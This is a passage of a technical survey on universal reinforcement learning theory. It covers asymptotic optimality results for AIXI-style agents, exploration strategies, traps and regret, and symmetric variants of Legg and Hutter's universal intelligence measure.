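The proof of the first result takes a policy that is strongly optimal in one environment and constructs a second environment in which it is not. In the first, *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that is about to choose *down* three times in a row has a value of at most $0.9^3 \cdot 0.5 \approx 0.36$, while the optimum is 0.5, so a strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often. Let $T$ be a step after the last such run. The second environment is the same until $T$, but after that, if the agent chooses *down* three times in a row, the third *down* and every later one give a reward of 1. The policy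 never makes such a run after $T$, so it receives the same percepts as before and its value never exceeds 0.5. Always choosing *down* would be worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The shortfall therefore stays at least 0.31 forever, and the policy is not strongly optimal in the second environment. For other computable discount weights, the proof uses a run of suitable length and gets a shortfall of at least 1/4.

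The proof of the second result uses an environment that runs the agent's own program and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent takes a different action from the one the program outputs. The proof that AIXI is incomputable uses a similar construction.

For the third result, the weight remaining at step $t$ is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, so the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. *Up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives 1/4. Choosing *down* at every step from $t$ to $2t$ lowers the average value over the agent's whole life by at least 1/64, so a weakly optimal policy does this only finitely often. The second environment then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that completes such a stretch. Half of the remaining weight lies beyond step $2t$, so the stretch would have a value of at least $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac58$. An agent with such a long horizon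 can always have missed something that it would need a fixed fraction of its life to find.

Unlike a deterministic policy, a stochastic policy can get around the first result by making the run of three *downs* ever less likely while still making it infinitely often. For example, it could choose *down* at each step $t$ independently with probability $t^{-1/3}$. This probability tends to 0, and so does the expected loss of reward from exploring. Three *downs* in a row have a probability of about $1/t$, which is high enough for them to occur infinitely often.

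A fixed schedule of random exploration isn't enough for every environment. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may miss effects that occur only at rare steps. If a lever works only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, such an agent will explore at those steps an average of $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ times over its entire life. Schedules that decay more slowly fail for rarer levers. The more general methods therefore tie exploration to what the agent still has to learn.

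### Exploring for information

Lattimore and Hutter gave the first positive result in the same paper, for geometric discounting and deterministic environments. Their agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $k$, it also starts a burst of $\log k$ random actions with probability $1/k$. If the agent's model keeps making it lose reward, a long enough burst will eventually happen to follow the truly optimal policy and refute the model. The bursts take up fewer than a hundred of the first million steps on average (with natural logarithms), so the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

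BayesExp replaces random bursts of exploration with purposeful ones. It comes from Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis and from *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014), which also bounds the number of steps at which an agent of this kind is clearly suboptimal. BayesExp normally acts as AIXI does, but it also calculates how much it could expect to learn over its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold that slowly shrinks to 0, it spends that horizon following the policy from which it expects to learn the most.

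It measures learning by the information gain of a stretch of history $h'$ that follows $h$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h h') \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's updated and previous beliefs, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the earlier lever example, the agent gave probability 1/17 to the generous environment, and AIXI with $\gamma = 0.9$ never tried the right lever. One pull would reveal which environment the agent is in, so the expected information gain equals the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the two environments, about 0.32 bits. BayesExp pulls the right lever once its threshold falls below this value.

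The calculation of information gain uses rewards only as data. Adding a constant to every reward or reversing every sign does not change the information gain, provided that each altered environment keeps the weight of the original, but it may change how the agent acts when it is not exploring.

The agent cannot be distracted forever, because a prior with finite entropy contains only a finite amount of information to gain. To make the entropy finite, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) replaces the usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ with weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$. BayesExp also needs an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise a single burst of exploration could take up a fixed fraction of its life, as in the third impossibility result. Under these conditions, BayesExp is weakly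 asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

The agent in the 2019 paper, Inq (for "inquisitive"), achieves the strong version. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each the most informative plan for $m$ steps, and takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit of $\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$. For five steps the limit is 1/150. Inq draws again at every step, so it must choose a five-step expedition five times in a row to complete it. If it instead committed to whole expeditions, it would have a large shortfall each time it set out, like the agent that pulls the bad lever twice.

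The theorem requires a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal without this restriction. They also note that a simple modification extends the second impossibility result to stochastic policies. Inq is incomputable, and this extension means that no computable agent could replace it in the full class.

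### Exploring by guessing or hoping

William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore in 1933, for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. In the version by Leike and colleagues, the agent

1. draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs,
2. follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon,
3. updates its beliefs and draws again.

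In the lever example, the agent draws the generous environment with probability 1/17, so it first tries the right lever after 17 draws on average. If that lever gives reward, the agent's beliefs settle and it keeps pulling the lever. More generally, the probability of the true environment never shrinks to 0, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how much reward the optimal policy yields. The agent also eventually draws and refutes any environment that wrongly predicts more reward.

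Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, with finitely many actions and percepts, rewards from 0 to 1 and any discount weights with a finite sum. The horizon is unrestricted. This doesn't contradict the third impossibility result, because optimality in mean permits very long mistakes if they become improbable, like the stretches in the last row of the table.

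Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to a policy for a whole horizon. In the paper's counterexample, action β gives a reward of 1/2, and taking action α twice might lead to something better but never does. After one α, the agent would do best to turn back, which is worth $\gamma/2$, or 0.45 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Instead it takes α again, which is worth at most $\gamma^2/2$, or 0.405, and it does this infinitely often. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal in 2020, but the earlier proof doesn't establish this.

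The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward by AIXI's standard. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.95. Of 100 other levers, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ keeps pulling the 0.95 lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one, which gives 0.05 more per step.

An optimistic agent assumes that it is in whichever remaining environment offers the highest value, and follows the best policy for that environment. Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves the result in its title for finite and compact classes of environments. (A compact class may be infinite, but finitely many of its members approximate all the rest.) In a finite deterministic class, if nothing contradicts the agent's model over the next effective horizon, the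 agent receives the value the model predicted, which is at least as high as the true optimum. The agent can therefore fall far short of the optimum only within one horizon before a contradiction. With ten environments, there can be at most nine contradictions. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the tolerance is 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps, so the shortfall exceeds 0.01 at no more than 396 steps.

The bound depends on the agent running out of environments in which an untried test leads to high reward. The class of all computable environments always contains another one, where the reward is 1 forever after some test the agent has not yet tried, so the same rule would give no such bound for that class.

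### AIQI: predicting returns instead of percepts

All of these agents model their environment. Kim and Lee introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) in February 2026 as the first model-free agent with an optimality proof in this setting. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and never predicts the percepts themselves. The quantity it predicts is the return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$:

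$$R = (1-\gamma)\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1}\right), \qquad z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R \rfloor}{M}.$$

With $M = 10$, a return of 0.476 becomes 0.4. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, $z_t$ can take only the $M$ values $0, \frac1M, \dots, \frac{M-1}{M}$, and rounding down changes a return by less than $1/M$. Unbounded rewards would need infinitely many values. Rewards from −1 to 1 would work after rescaling, but would need twice as many values to keep the same precision on the original scale.

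AIQI predicts $z_t$ with a Bayesian mixture, as AIXI predicts percepts. The return from step $t$ is not known until $H$ steps have passed, so AIQI uses $N$ separate predictors that take turns, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each handles one step in every $N$, so the return it last predicted is known by its next turn. The agent takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

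Kim and Lee proved that with probability 1 the shortfall eventually stays below any level above a chosen $\varepsilon$. For geometric discounting, the conditions are:

| Condition | With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 |
| Number of levels $M \ge 10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 |
| $H$ long enough to leave at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the discount weight | 66 steps |
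| Period $N \ge H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 steps |

The result extends to other discount weights that shrink at least as fast as some geometric sequence.

Kim and Lee also require what they call a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's mixture must contain the true distribution of returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's own future actions, which depend on the predictors, so the mixture must contain a description of an agent that uses that same mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device.

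The proof relies on constant exploration. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, every action has a probability of at least 0.0005 at each step, so any short sequence of actions keeps recurring. AIQI's predictions therefore also become accurate for behaviour it doesn't usually choose. Its preferred action is then nearly the best first step, given how it will act later. A chain of inequalities shows that a policy with only small one-step errors has a small overall error.

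The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result because Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out a final shortfall below 1/4 for deterministic policies, while AIQI sometimes acts at random. The theorem also allows a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ instead of 0, so AIQI's exploration never has to fade. However, the guarantee may take a long time to matter. In the *up* and *down* environment, an agent that prefers *up* would begin a run of three *downs* with a probability of about $0.0005^3$ at each step, or about once in eight billion steps.

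AIQI also depends on its own experience in a way that AIXI does not. Suppose each episode gives a reward of 0.2 if the first action is 2. If the first action is 1, the reward is 1 if all later actions are also 1, and 0 otherwise. A teacher who starts with 1 completes the sequence only 10% of the time. From the teacher's records, AIQI learns that action 1 yields 0.1 on average and action 2 yields 0.2, so it chooses 2 when it takes over. Kim and Lee use a similar construction to prove that AIQI is not self-optimising, meaning that it can fail on another policy's history even when some policy would succeed there.

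The agents' guarantees compare as follows. The proofs assume bounded rewards, since otherwise a reward beyond the effective horizon could still matter.

| Agent | Guarantee | Environments | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | Weak | All deterministic computable | Constant (geometric discounting) |
| BayesExp | Weak | All computable | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | Strong | All computable | Bounded |
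| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | Any |
| Optimism | Asymptotically optimal | Finite or compact classes | Constant (geometric discounting) |
| AIQI | Within $\varepsilon$, with probability 1 | Any class with a grain of truth | Bounded |

### Traps, recovery and regret

An agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives 0 forever after is strongly asymptotically optimal, as Cohen and colleagues note in the paper that introduces Inq. Definitions of asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and in a trap every policy is equally bad. Lattimore and Hutter had raised the same problem and thought it unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

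A stricter measure is regret, the expected reward that the agent has given up since the beginning:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right].$$

Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ tends to 0, so that the agent's average reward catches up with the best possible. No agent can achieve this in every computable environment, because one wrong first action may lead to hell. Leike and colleagues therefore add a recoverability condition:

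$$\sup_{\pi} \left| \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})] \right| \to 0.$$

The first term is the optimal value at step $t$ for an agent that has followed the optimal policy $\pi^*_\mu$ all along. The second is the optimal value for an agent that has followed $\pi$ until then. The condition requires that even the worst past behavior eventually makes no difference to an agent that starts acting optimally.

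If the environment is recoverable, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret. The theorem also requires discount weights that are positive and decreasing, with an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Without this last condition, the agent might keep spending a fixed fraction of its time exploring.

Geometric discounting satisfies the requirements on weights but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. For the motor from the first section, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal value is about 0.678 when the motor is cool and 0.630 when it is hot. In the long run, an operator who has always acted optimally finds it cool at 4/7 of steps, while one who has always run it fast eventually finds it hot. Their expected values differ by about 0.027, and this gap never shrinks, even though a single slow step is enough to cool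 the motor.

A growing horizon solves this. With weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent looks about 940 steps ahead at step 10,000 and about 9,200 ahead at step 1,000,000. Losing one step matters less as the horizon grows, though the horizon still shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age. Under such weights, a finite-state POMDP is recoverable if some policy leads from any state to any other.

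The converse of the theorem is false. The agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only about 20 units of reward in a million steps but is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

### The danger of trying everything

Traps make the definitions easy to satisfy, but Leike and colleagues note that an asymptotically optimal agent also has to explore every trap, because it might contain high rewards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter made this precise in 2020, assuming that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. They call this the No Heaven assumption.

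Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof resembles that of the impossibility theorem. If the agent carried out a plan only $n$ times from such a situation, it would behave the same way in an environment that matches the true one until the plan's next execution and then gives reward 1 forever. That environment is computable if the true one is, so the agent should be asymptotically optimal there too, but it would never carry out the plan again and so would miss the reward.

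Suppose that some recurring situation offers a plan with at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. After 500 separate attempts, the agent's chance of survival is at most 0.7%, and it never stops trying. In general, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent does not keep getting a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, since for a capable agent in the real world this would mean a great loss of ability. A slightly milder version of the theorem applies to weakly optimal agents. BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling face the problem even without the No Heaven assumption.

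The assumption depends on the top of the reward range, just as the Choquet value of an unfinished history depends on the bottom. Suppose the true environment always gives a reward of 1. If 1 is the highest permitted reward, the agent is already in heaven and the theorem does not apply. If a reward of 2 is also permitted, but this environment never gives it, the agent's present value is only 1/2 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, and the agent must keep searching because other environments in the class may give the higher reward.

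The theorem does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer who knew that cliffs contain no treasure could exclude the environments in which they do. Still, the theorem changes how one should judge AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal. One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, and was bothered that he could never safely find out. An agent that declines such experiments is not asymptotically optimal, and the paper describes AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable.

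As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. If its effective horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to 0. The mentor need not be an expert but must be trusted to avoid danger. If the mentor never tries the better lever, Mentee may keep pulling the worse one.

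## Can an intelligence measure treat reward and punishment alike?

Notions of optimality single out the best agents in a class. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale on which every agent has a place. In *Universal Intelligence* they start from the idea that intelligence is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu.$$

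Here $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments whose rewards are between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected total reward without discounting.

The score is an average, so a good agent can still fail in particular environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps each note after answering "Yes" and loses it after answering "No". A sensible player soon says "Yes" every time, but in round 13 the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player unable to notice the pattern might survive, but would do worse in the many simpler environments where the pattern continues. A specialist such as the chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among many.

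In 2026, Genewein and colleagues adopted this scale as their reference for general intelligence. They treat human-level AI and superintelligence as ranges on one continuum, so they do not need exact thresholds.

### Why an agent that ignores rewards scores above 0

Legg and Hutter expect an agent that acts at random to have the lowest score among agents that are not trying to fail. A random agent still collects reward in environments that give reward whatever the agent does. Suppose an environment with a complexity of 10 bits always gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. This environment adds $2^{-10}$ to every agent's score, and no other environment can reduce that score, because no reward is negative. Even an agent that tries to collect as little reward as possible therefore scores above 0.

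Leike and Hutter find the same for a version with discounting. Heaven and hell are both computable, so every score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the random agent's score from every agent's score would make acting at random score 0. But an agent that always pulls the left lever could still score above or below 0, depending on whether the universal machine has shorter programs for environments that favour the left lever. Neither agent learns anything, so a difference between their scores reflects only the choice of machine.

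### Mirror images of agents and environments

The negative rewards that Alexander and Hutter allow can cancel such lucky gains, and their duals make the cancellation exact. If $\bar h$ is the history $h$ with the sign of every reward changed, the duals of an agent $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ are

$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid \bar h), \qquad \bar\mu(o, r \mid h) = \mu(o, -r \mid \bar h).$$

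The dual environment changes signs twice, once in the history, because $\mu$ may depend on past rewards, and once in the reward it gives. By Theorem 5, the dual agent in the dual environment earns exactly the negative of the original total:

$$V^{\bar\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -V^\pi_\mu.$$

This holds because changing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of a history's total reward but leaves the probability of each action and percept unchanged, so mirrored histories are equally likely.

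For example, suppose $\mu$ has two levers and allows two pulls. Each left pull gives 1/2, each right pull gives −1/4, and all other rewards are 0. In $\bar\mu$, left gives −1/2 and right gives 1/4. The agent $\pi$ pulls left first, then repeats its pull after a reward and switches levers after a punishment. Its dual also pulls left first, but switches after a reward and repeats after a punishment.

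| Agent | Total in $\mu$ | Total in $\bar\mu$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4 | 3/4 |
| $\bar\pi$ | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | −1/2 − 1/2 = −1 | −3/4 |
| Always left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always right | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

$\pi$ gets 1 in $\mu$ and $\bar\pi$ gets −1 in $\bar\mu$, as the theorem requires. If both environments have a weight of 1/8, together they contribute 3/32 to the score of $\pi$, −3/32 to the score of $\bar\pi$, and 0 to the scores of the agents that ignore rewards.

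If $\mu$ has a weight of 1/8 and $\bar\mu$ has a weight of 1/16, the contributions are 7/64 for $\pi$ and −1/32 for $\bar\pi$, which are no longer negatives of each other. Always pulling left now earns 1/16. The symmetry depends on $\mu$ and $\bar\mu$ having the same complexity, which an ordinary universal machine does not guarantee.

### Writing an environment as bits

An environment maps each history to a probability distribution over percepts. Universal machines work only with bit strings, so an environment can have a shortest program only if a code $c$ writes every history and every distribution as a string of bits. Each distribution has a finite description because its probabilities are rational. Most authors leave this code implicit, but Alexander and Hutter's proof depends on it.

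A program $p$ for $\mu$ is a bit string such that, for every history $h$,

$$U(p\,c(h)) = c(\mu(\cdot \mid h)).$$

The input on the left is the program followed directly by the code of the history, and the output is the code of the whole distribution over the next percept. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest such program, so it depends on both the code and the machine.

The machine has to be prefix-free, like those in AIXI's definition, so that the weights have a finite sum. Here this means that if the machine halts on some input, it never halts on a longer input that begins with that one. The machine halts on each environment's shortest program followed by the $b$-bit code of the empty history. Since none of these inputs begins with another, the terms $2^{-(K(\mu)+b)}$ add up to at most 1, so the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ add up to at most $2^b$.

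The code must also be prefix-free, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another. Otherwise a program for an environment would have to make the machine halt both on some input and on a longer input that begins with it.

For their symmetric machine, Alexander and Hutter also need the code to be suffix-free, meaning no code word is the ending of another. The code words 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on are prefix-free but not suffix-free, because they all end in 0. With this code, the input 0110 could be the program 011 followed by the history 0, the program 01 followed by 10, or the program 0 followed by 110.

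The code words 11, 101, 1001, 10001 and so on are prefix-free and suffix-free, so an input that ends in 101 can only end with the history 101. Alexander and Hutter suggest a similar code made of bytes, in which every word starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing bracket, and has no brackets in between.

### Programs that begin with POS or NEG

The construction starts from any prefix-free universal machine $U_0$ and a code that is both prefix-free and suffix-free. On the new machine $U$, every program begins with a keyword of one bit, which is 0 for POS and 1 for NEG. If the input is POS followed by $x$, $U$ does what $U_0$ does on $x$. If the input is NEG followed by $x$, $U$ takes three steps:

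1. It finds the history $h$ whose code stands at the end of $x$, so that $x = p\,c(h)$.
2. It changes the sign of every reward in $h$ and runs $U_0$ on $p\,c(\bar h)$.
3. If the result is the code of a distribution over percepts, it changes the sign of every reward in that distribution and prints the new code. Otherwise it runs forever.

Suffix-freeness matters in step 1 because without it, $x$ might split into a program and a history in several ways, and step 2 would be ambiguous.

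If $p$ is a program for $\mu$ on the old machine, POS followed by $p$ is a program for $\mu$ on the new one, and NEG followed by $p$ is an equally long program for $\bar\mu$. This gives

$$K_U(\mu) = K_U(\bar\mu) = 1 + \min\bigl(K_{U_0}(\mu),\, K_{U_0}(\bar\mu)\bigr).$$

If the old machine needs 20 bits for $\mu$ and 27 for $\bar\mu$, the new one needs 21 for each. Alexander and Hutter see the keyword as removing a bias. Reinforcement learning could equally well have treated negative numbers as good, so a program should specify which convention it uses.

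The construction as printed has a small gap, because $U$ may not be prefix-free. If $U_0$ halts on $p\,c(\bar h)$ but not on $p\,c(h)$, it may also halt on longer inputs that begin with $p\,c(h)$. Then $U$ could halt both on NEG followed by $p\,c(h)$ and on a longer input that begins the same way. We can fix this by letting $U$ halt on NEG followed by $x$ only if $U_0$ also halts on $x$ itself. This doesn't affect programs for environments, since they halt on every history.

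### The symmetry theorem

On a machine with $K(\mu) = K(\bar\mu)$ for every computable environment, the score of the dual agent follows in a few steps:

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\bar\pi}_\mu = -\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\bar\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

The second equality follows from Theorem 5 applied to $\bar\pi$ and $\mu$, and the third from the equal complexities. The last holds because the dual of every admissible environment is admissible. As $\mu$ runs through all admissible environments, so does $\bar\mu$, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum.

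An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. The sums in the lever table show both results on a small scale.

This corollary also covers agents that make good use of their observations. Suppose an environment always shows the agent an arrow pointing to the lever with the reward. An agent that follows arrows does well there, but in the dual environment the same arrow points to the lever with the punishment. Because the two environments have equal weights, this agent averages zero reward across them. An agent that checks where the arrows lead can do well in both. Anyone who thinks that helpful signs are simpler than misleading ones has a reason to reject this kind of machine.

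Symmetry around 0 would also hold in environments where the percepts may stop, if each missing percept counts as a reward of 0, since 0 is its own opposite. Symmetry is harder to achieve with rewards from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter reverse these rewards by replacing $r$ with $1 - r$, and consider it natural to choose a symmetric prior so that the random agent scores 1/2. But if percepts arrive for only a share $S$ of the discounted future, the random agent's values in an environment and its mirror image add up to $S$ instead of 1. Any weight on environments where percepts stop would then lower the random agent's score below 1/2.

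### Estimating the score by running programs

Legg and Veness had already used a reward-reversing bit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2013. They credit Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) with the idea that random agents should score 0.

No program can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, so Legg and Veness estimated it by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, an eight-symbol programming language, after adding an instruction that writes a random symbol. Random generation produces short programs more often, so a plain average of an agent's total rewards already gives simple environments more weight. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Many 30-symbol programs seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

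Each program read the agent's actions and printed an observation and a reward, which was scaled to lie between −100 and 100. The first bit determined whether to change the reward's sign. No suffix-free code was needed because the input contained only actions, with no past rewards to reverse. Any program that took more than 1,000 computation steps in one cycle was discarded, because some programs never stop.

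They ran every program twice, once with the bit off and once with it on. For the random agent, the two totals tend to cancel, which makes the estimate much more precise. For other agents, efficiency typically improved by less than a factor of 1.5, because an agent that learns can do well in both runs, so its totals cancel less.

With 10,000 samples, the random agent scored 0, as expected. In episodes of 100,000 steps, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action scored higher than the random agent, and three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of actions, scored higher still. MC-AIXI, a working approximation of AIXI, scored highest, but it learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter episodes. The results were qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of rewards and observations.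 However, these are all variants of one language, and Legg and Veness counted the whole experiment as a single data point on whether a natural machine gives sensible scores.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) describes an attempt to replicate the experiment. The simpler learning agents' scores were close to the original ones, but MC-AIXI's scores differed.

### Mixing an agent with its dual

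Alexander and Hutter also argue informally for symmetry. They consider an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then acts as either $\pi$ or $\bar\pi$ for the whole interaction. Its score should be the average of their two scores. Its dual is the same agent with heads and tails swapped, which makes no meaningful difference, so its score should be 0. The scores of $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ must then be opposite.

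In this theory, however, an agent is a function from histories to action probabilities, with nowhere to store the result of a coin toss. Alexander and colleagues solved this problem in 2023. Let $P^\pi(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the actions in $h$. The mixture of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is the agent

$$\sigma(a \mid h) = \frac{w_1 P^{\pi_1}(ha) + w_2 P^{\pi_2}(ha)}{w_1 P^{\pi_1}(h) + w_2 P^{\pi_2}(h)}.$$

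If the denominator is 0, all actions get the same probability. The record of past actions replaces the stored coin toss. For example, an equal mixture of "always left" and "always right" pulls left first with probability 1/2. If it pulls left first, the formula gives left a probability of 1 from then on. An agent that tossed a new coin before every pull would keep switching between left and right.

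Alexander and colleagues prove that a mixture's expected total reward in every environment is the weighted average of its members' expected totals. Its score is therefore the weighted average of its members' scores, under $\Upsilon$ and any other measure that sums an agent's expected totals over environments with fixed non-negative weights.

They use this result to compare two requirements for such a measure. Weak symmetry requires every self-dual agent, meaning one with $\bar\pi = \pi$, to score 0. Strong symmetry requires $\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$ for every agent. Strong symmetry implies weak symmetry. The converse also holds, because an equal mixture of any $\pi$ and its dual is self-dual and so scores 0 under weak symmetry. The mixture's score is also the average of $\Upsilon(\pi)$ and $\Upsilon(\bar\pi)$, so $\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$.

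Requiring a score of 0 only for agents that ignore rewards would not be enough. Suppose a measure gives equal weight to the lever environment $\mu$ and to an environment that gives the same total reward as $\bar\mu$ for the same pulls, but all of it after the second pull. An agent that ignores rewards gets opposite totals in the two environments, so it scores 0. Another agent pulls left first, repeats its pull after any reward or punishment, and changes levers after a 0. It is self-dual because it reacts only to the size of a reward, not its sign. It gets 1 in $\mu$ and −1/4 in the other environment, so its score is positive.

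Alexander and colleagues see the equivalence as some justification for considering symmetry an inherently desirable property of a universal machine. Leike and Hutter asked in 2015 what such properties might be, and both symmetry papers offer their condition as an answer.

### Should a negative score count as intelligence?

On a symmetric machine, scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high, since changing the signs of all rewards turns one task into the other. One could therefore use the absolute value $|\Upsilon|$ as the measure of intelligence. Alexander and Hutter compare an agent with a negative score to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every one right. They quote Socrates, who says in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person who tried to lie would often tell the truth by accident. The absolute value also fits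 better with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently.

The argument for keeping the sign is that $\Upsilon$ measures performance, and an agent that collects punishments performs badly. Alexander and Hutter consider both measures valid, one for performance and the other for the ability to push rewards consistently in one direction.

Consistency matters here because an equal mixture of an agent and its dual scores 0 on both measures, even if the agent and its dual each have a high absolute score. With absolute values, a mixture's score is therefore no longer the average of its members' scores.

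If we knew that an agent's score was negative, we could make the agent useful by reversing the sign of every reward before it arrived. Alexander and Hutter therefore ask whether a program could compute the sign of the score from a description of the agent. On some asymmetric machines this is trivial, because one very simple environment gives every agent a total reward of 1 and outweighs all the others, so the score is always positive.

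On some symmetric machines, no program can determine the sign of every agent's score, even if it has to be right only when the score is not 0. Alexander and Hutter sketch an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter a program $T$. If the agent does so, the environment gives −0.51, then 0 while it runs $T$, and finally 1 if $T$ halts. Their machine gives this environment and its dual enough weight to outweigh all the others, so the sign of an agent's score can depend on whether $T$ halts.

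Suppose an agent enters $T$ if the first reward is 0.01 and does nothing if it is −0.01. In the environment, its total reward is 0.5 if $T$ halts and −0.5 if it does not. In the dual, its total is −0.01. The sum is therefore 0.49 if $T$ halts and −0.51 if it does not, so computing its sign would determine whether $T$ halts, which no program can do for every $T$. The first reward is necessary because it lets the agent distinguish the environment from its dual. Without it, the two totals would cancel.

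Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable on any symmetric machine.

### The weights that symmetry leaves free

Apart from environments that are their own duals, the score is a sum with one term for each dual pair:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\{\mu, \bar\mu\}} 2^{-K(\mu)} \bigl(V^\pi_\mu + V^\pi_{\bar\mu}\bigr).$$

Symmetry makes the two weights within a pair equal, but it doesn't constrain the weights of different pairs relative to each other. Those relative weights can determine whether an agent or its dual has the positive score.

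For example, consider a second pair of environments with two levers and two pulls. In one, the first pull gives 1/4 whichever lever the agent chooses. Pulling the same lever again then gives −3/4, and changing levers gives 3/4. In the dual, all signs are reversed. The agent $\pi$ from the lever table repeats after a reward, so it gets −1/2 in the first environment. It changes after a punishment, so it gets −1 in the dual. If the original pair has weight $w_1$ and the new one has weight $w_2$, together they contribute

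$$\tfrac34 w_1 - \tfrac32 w_2$$

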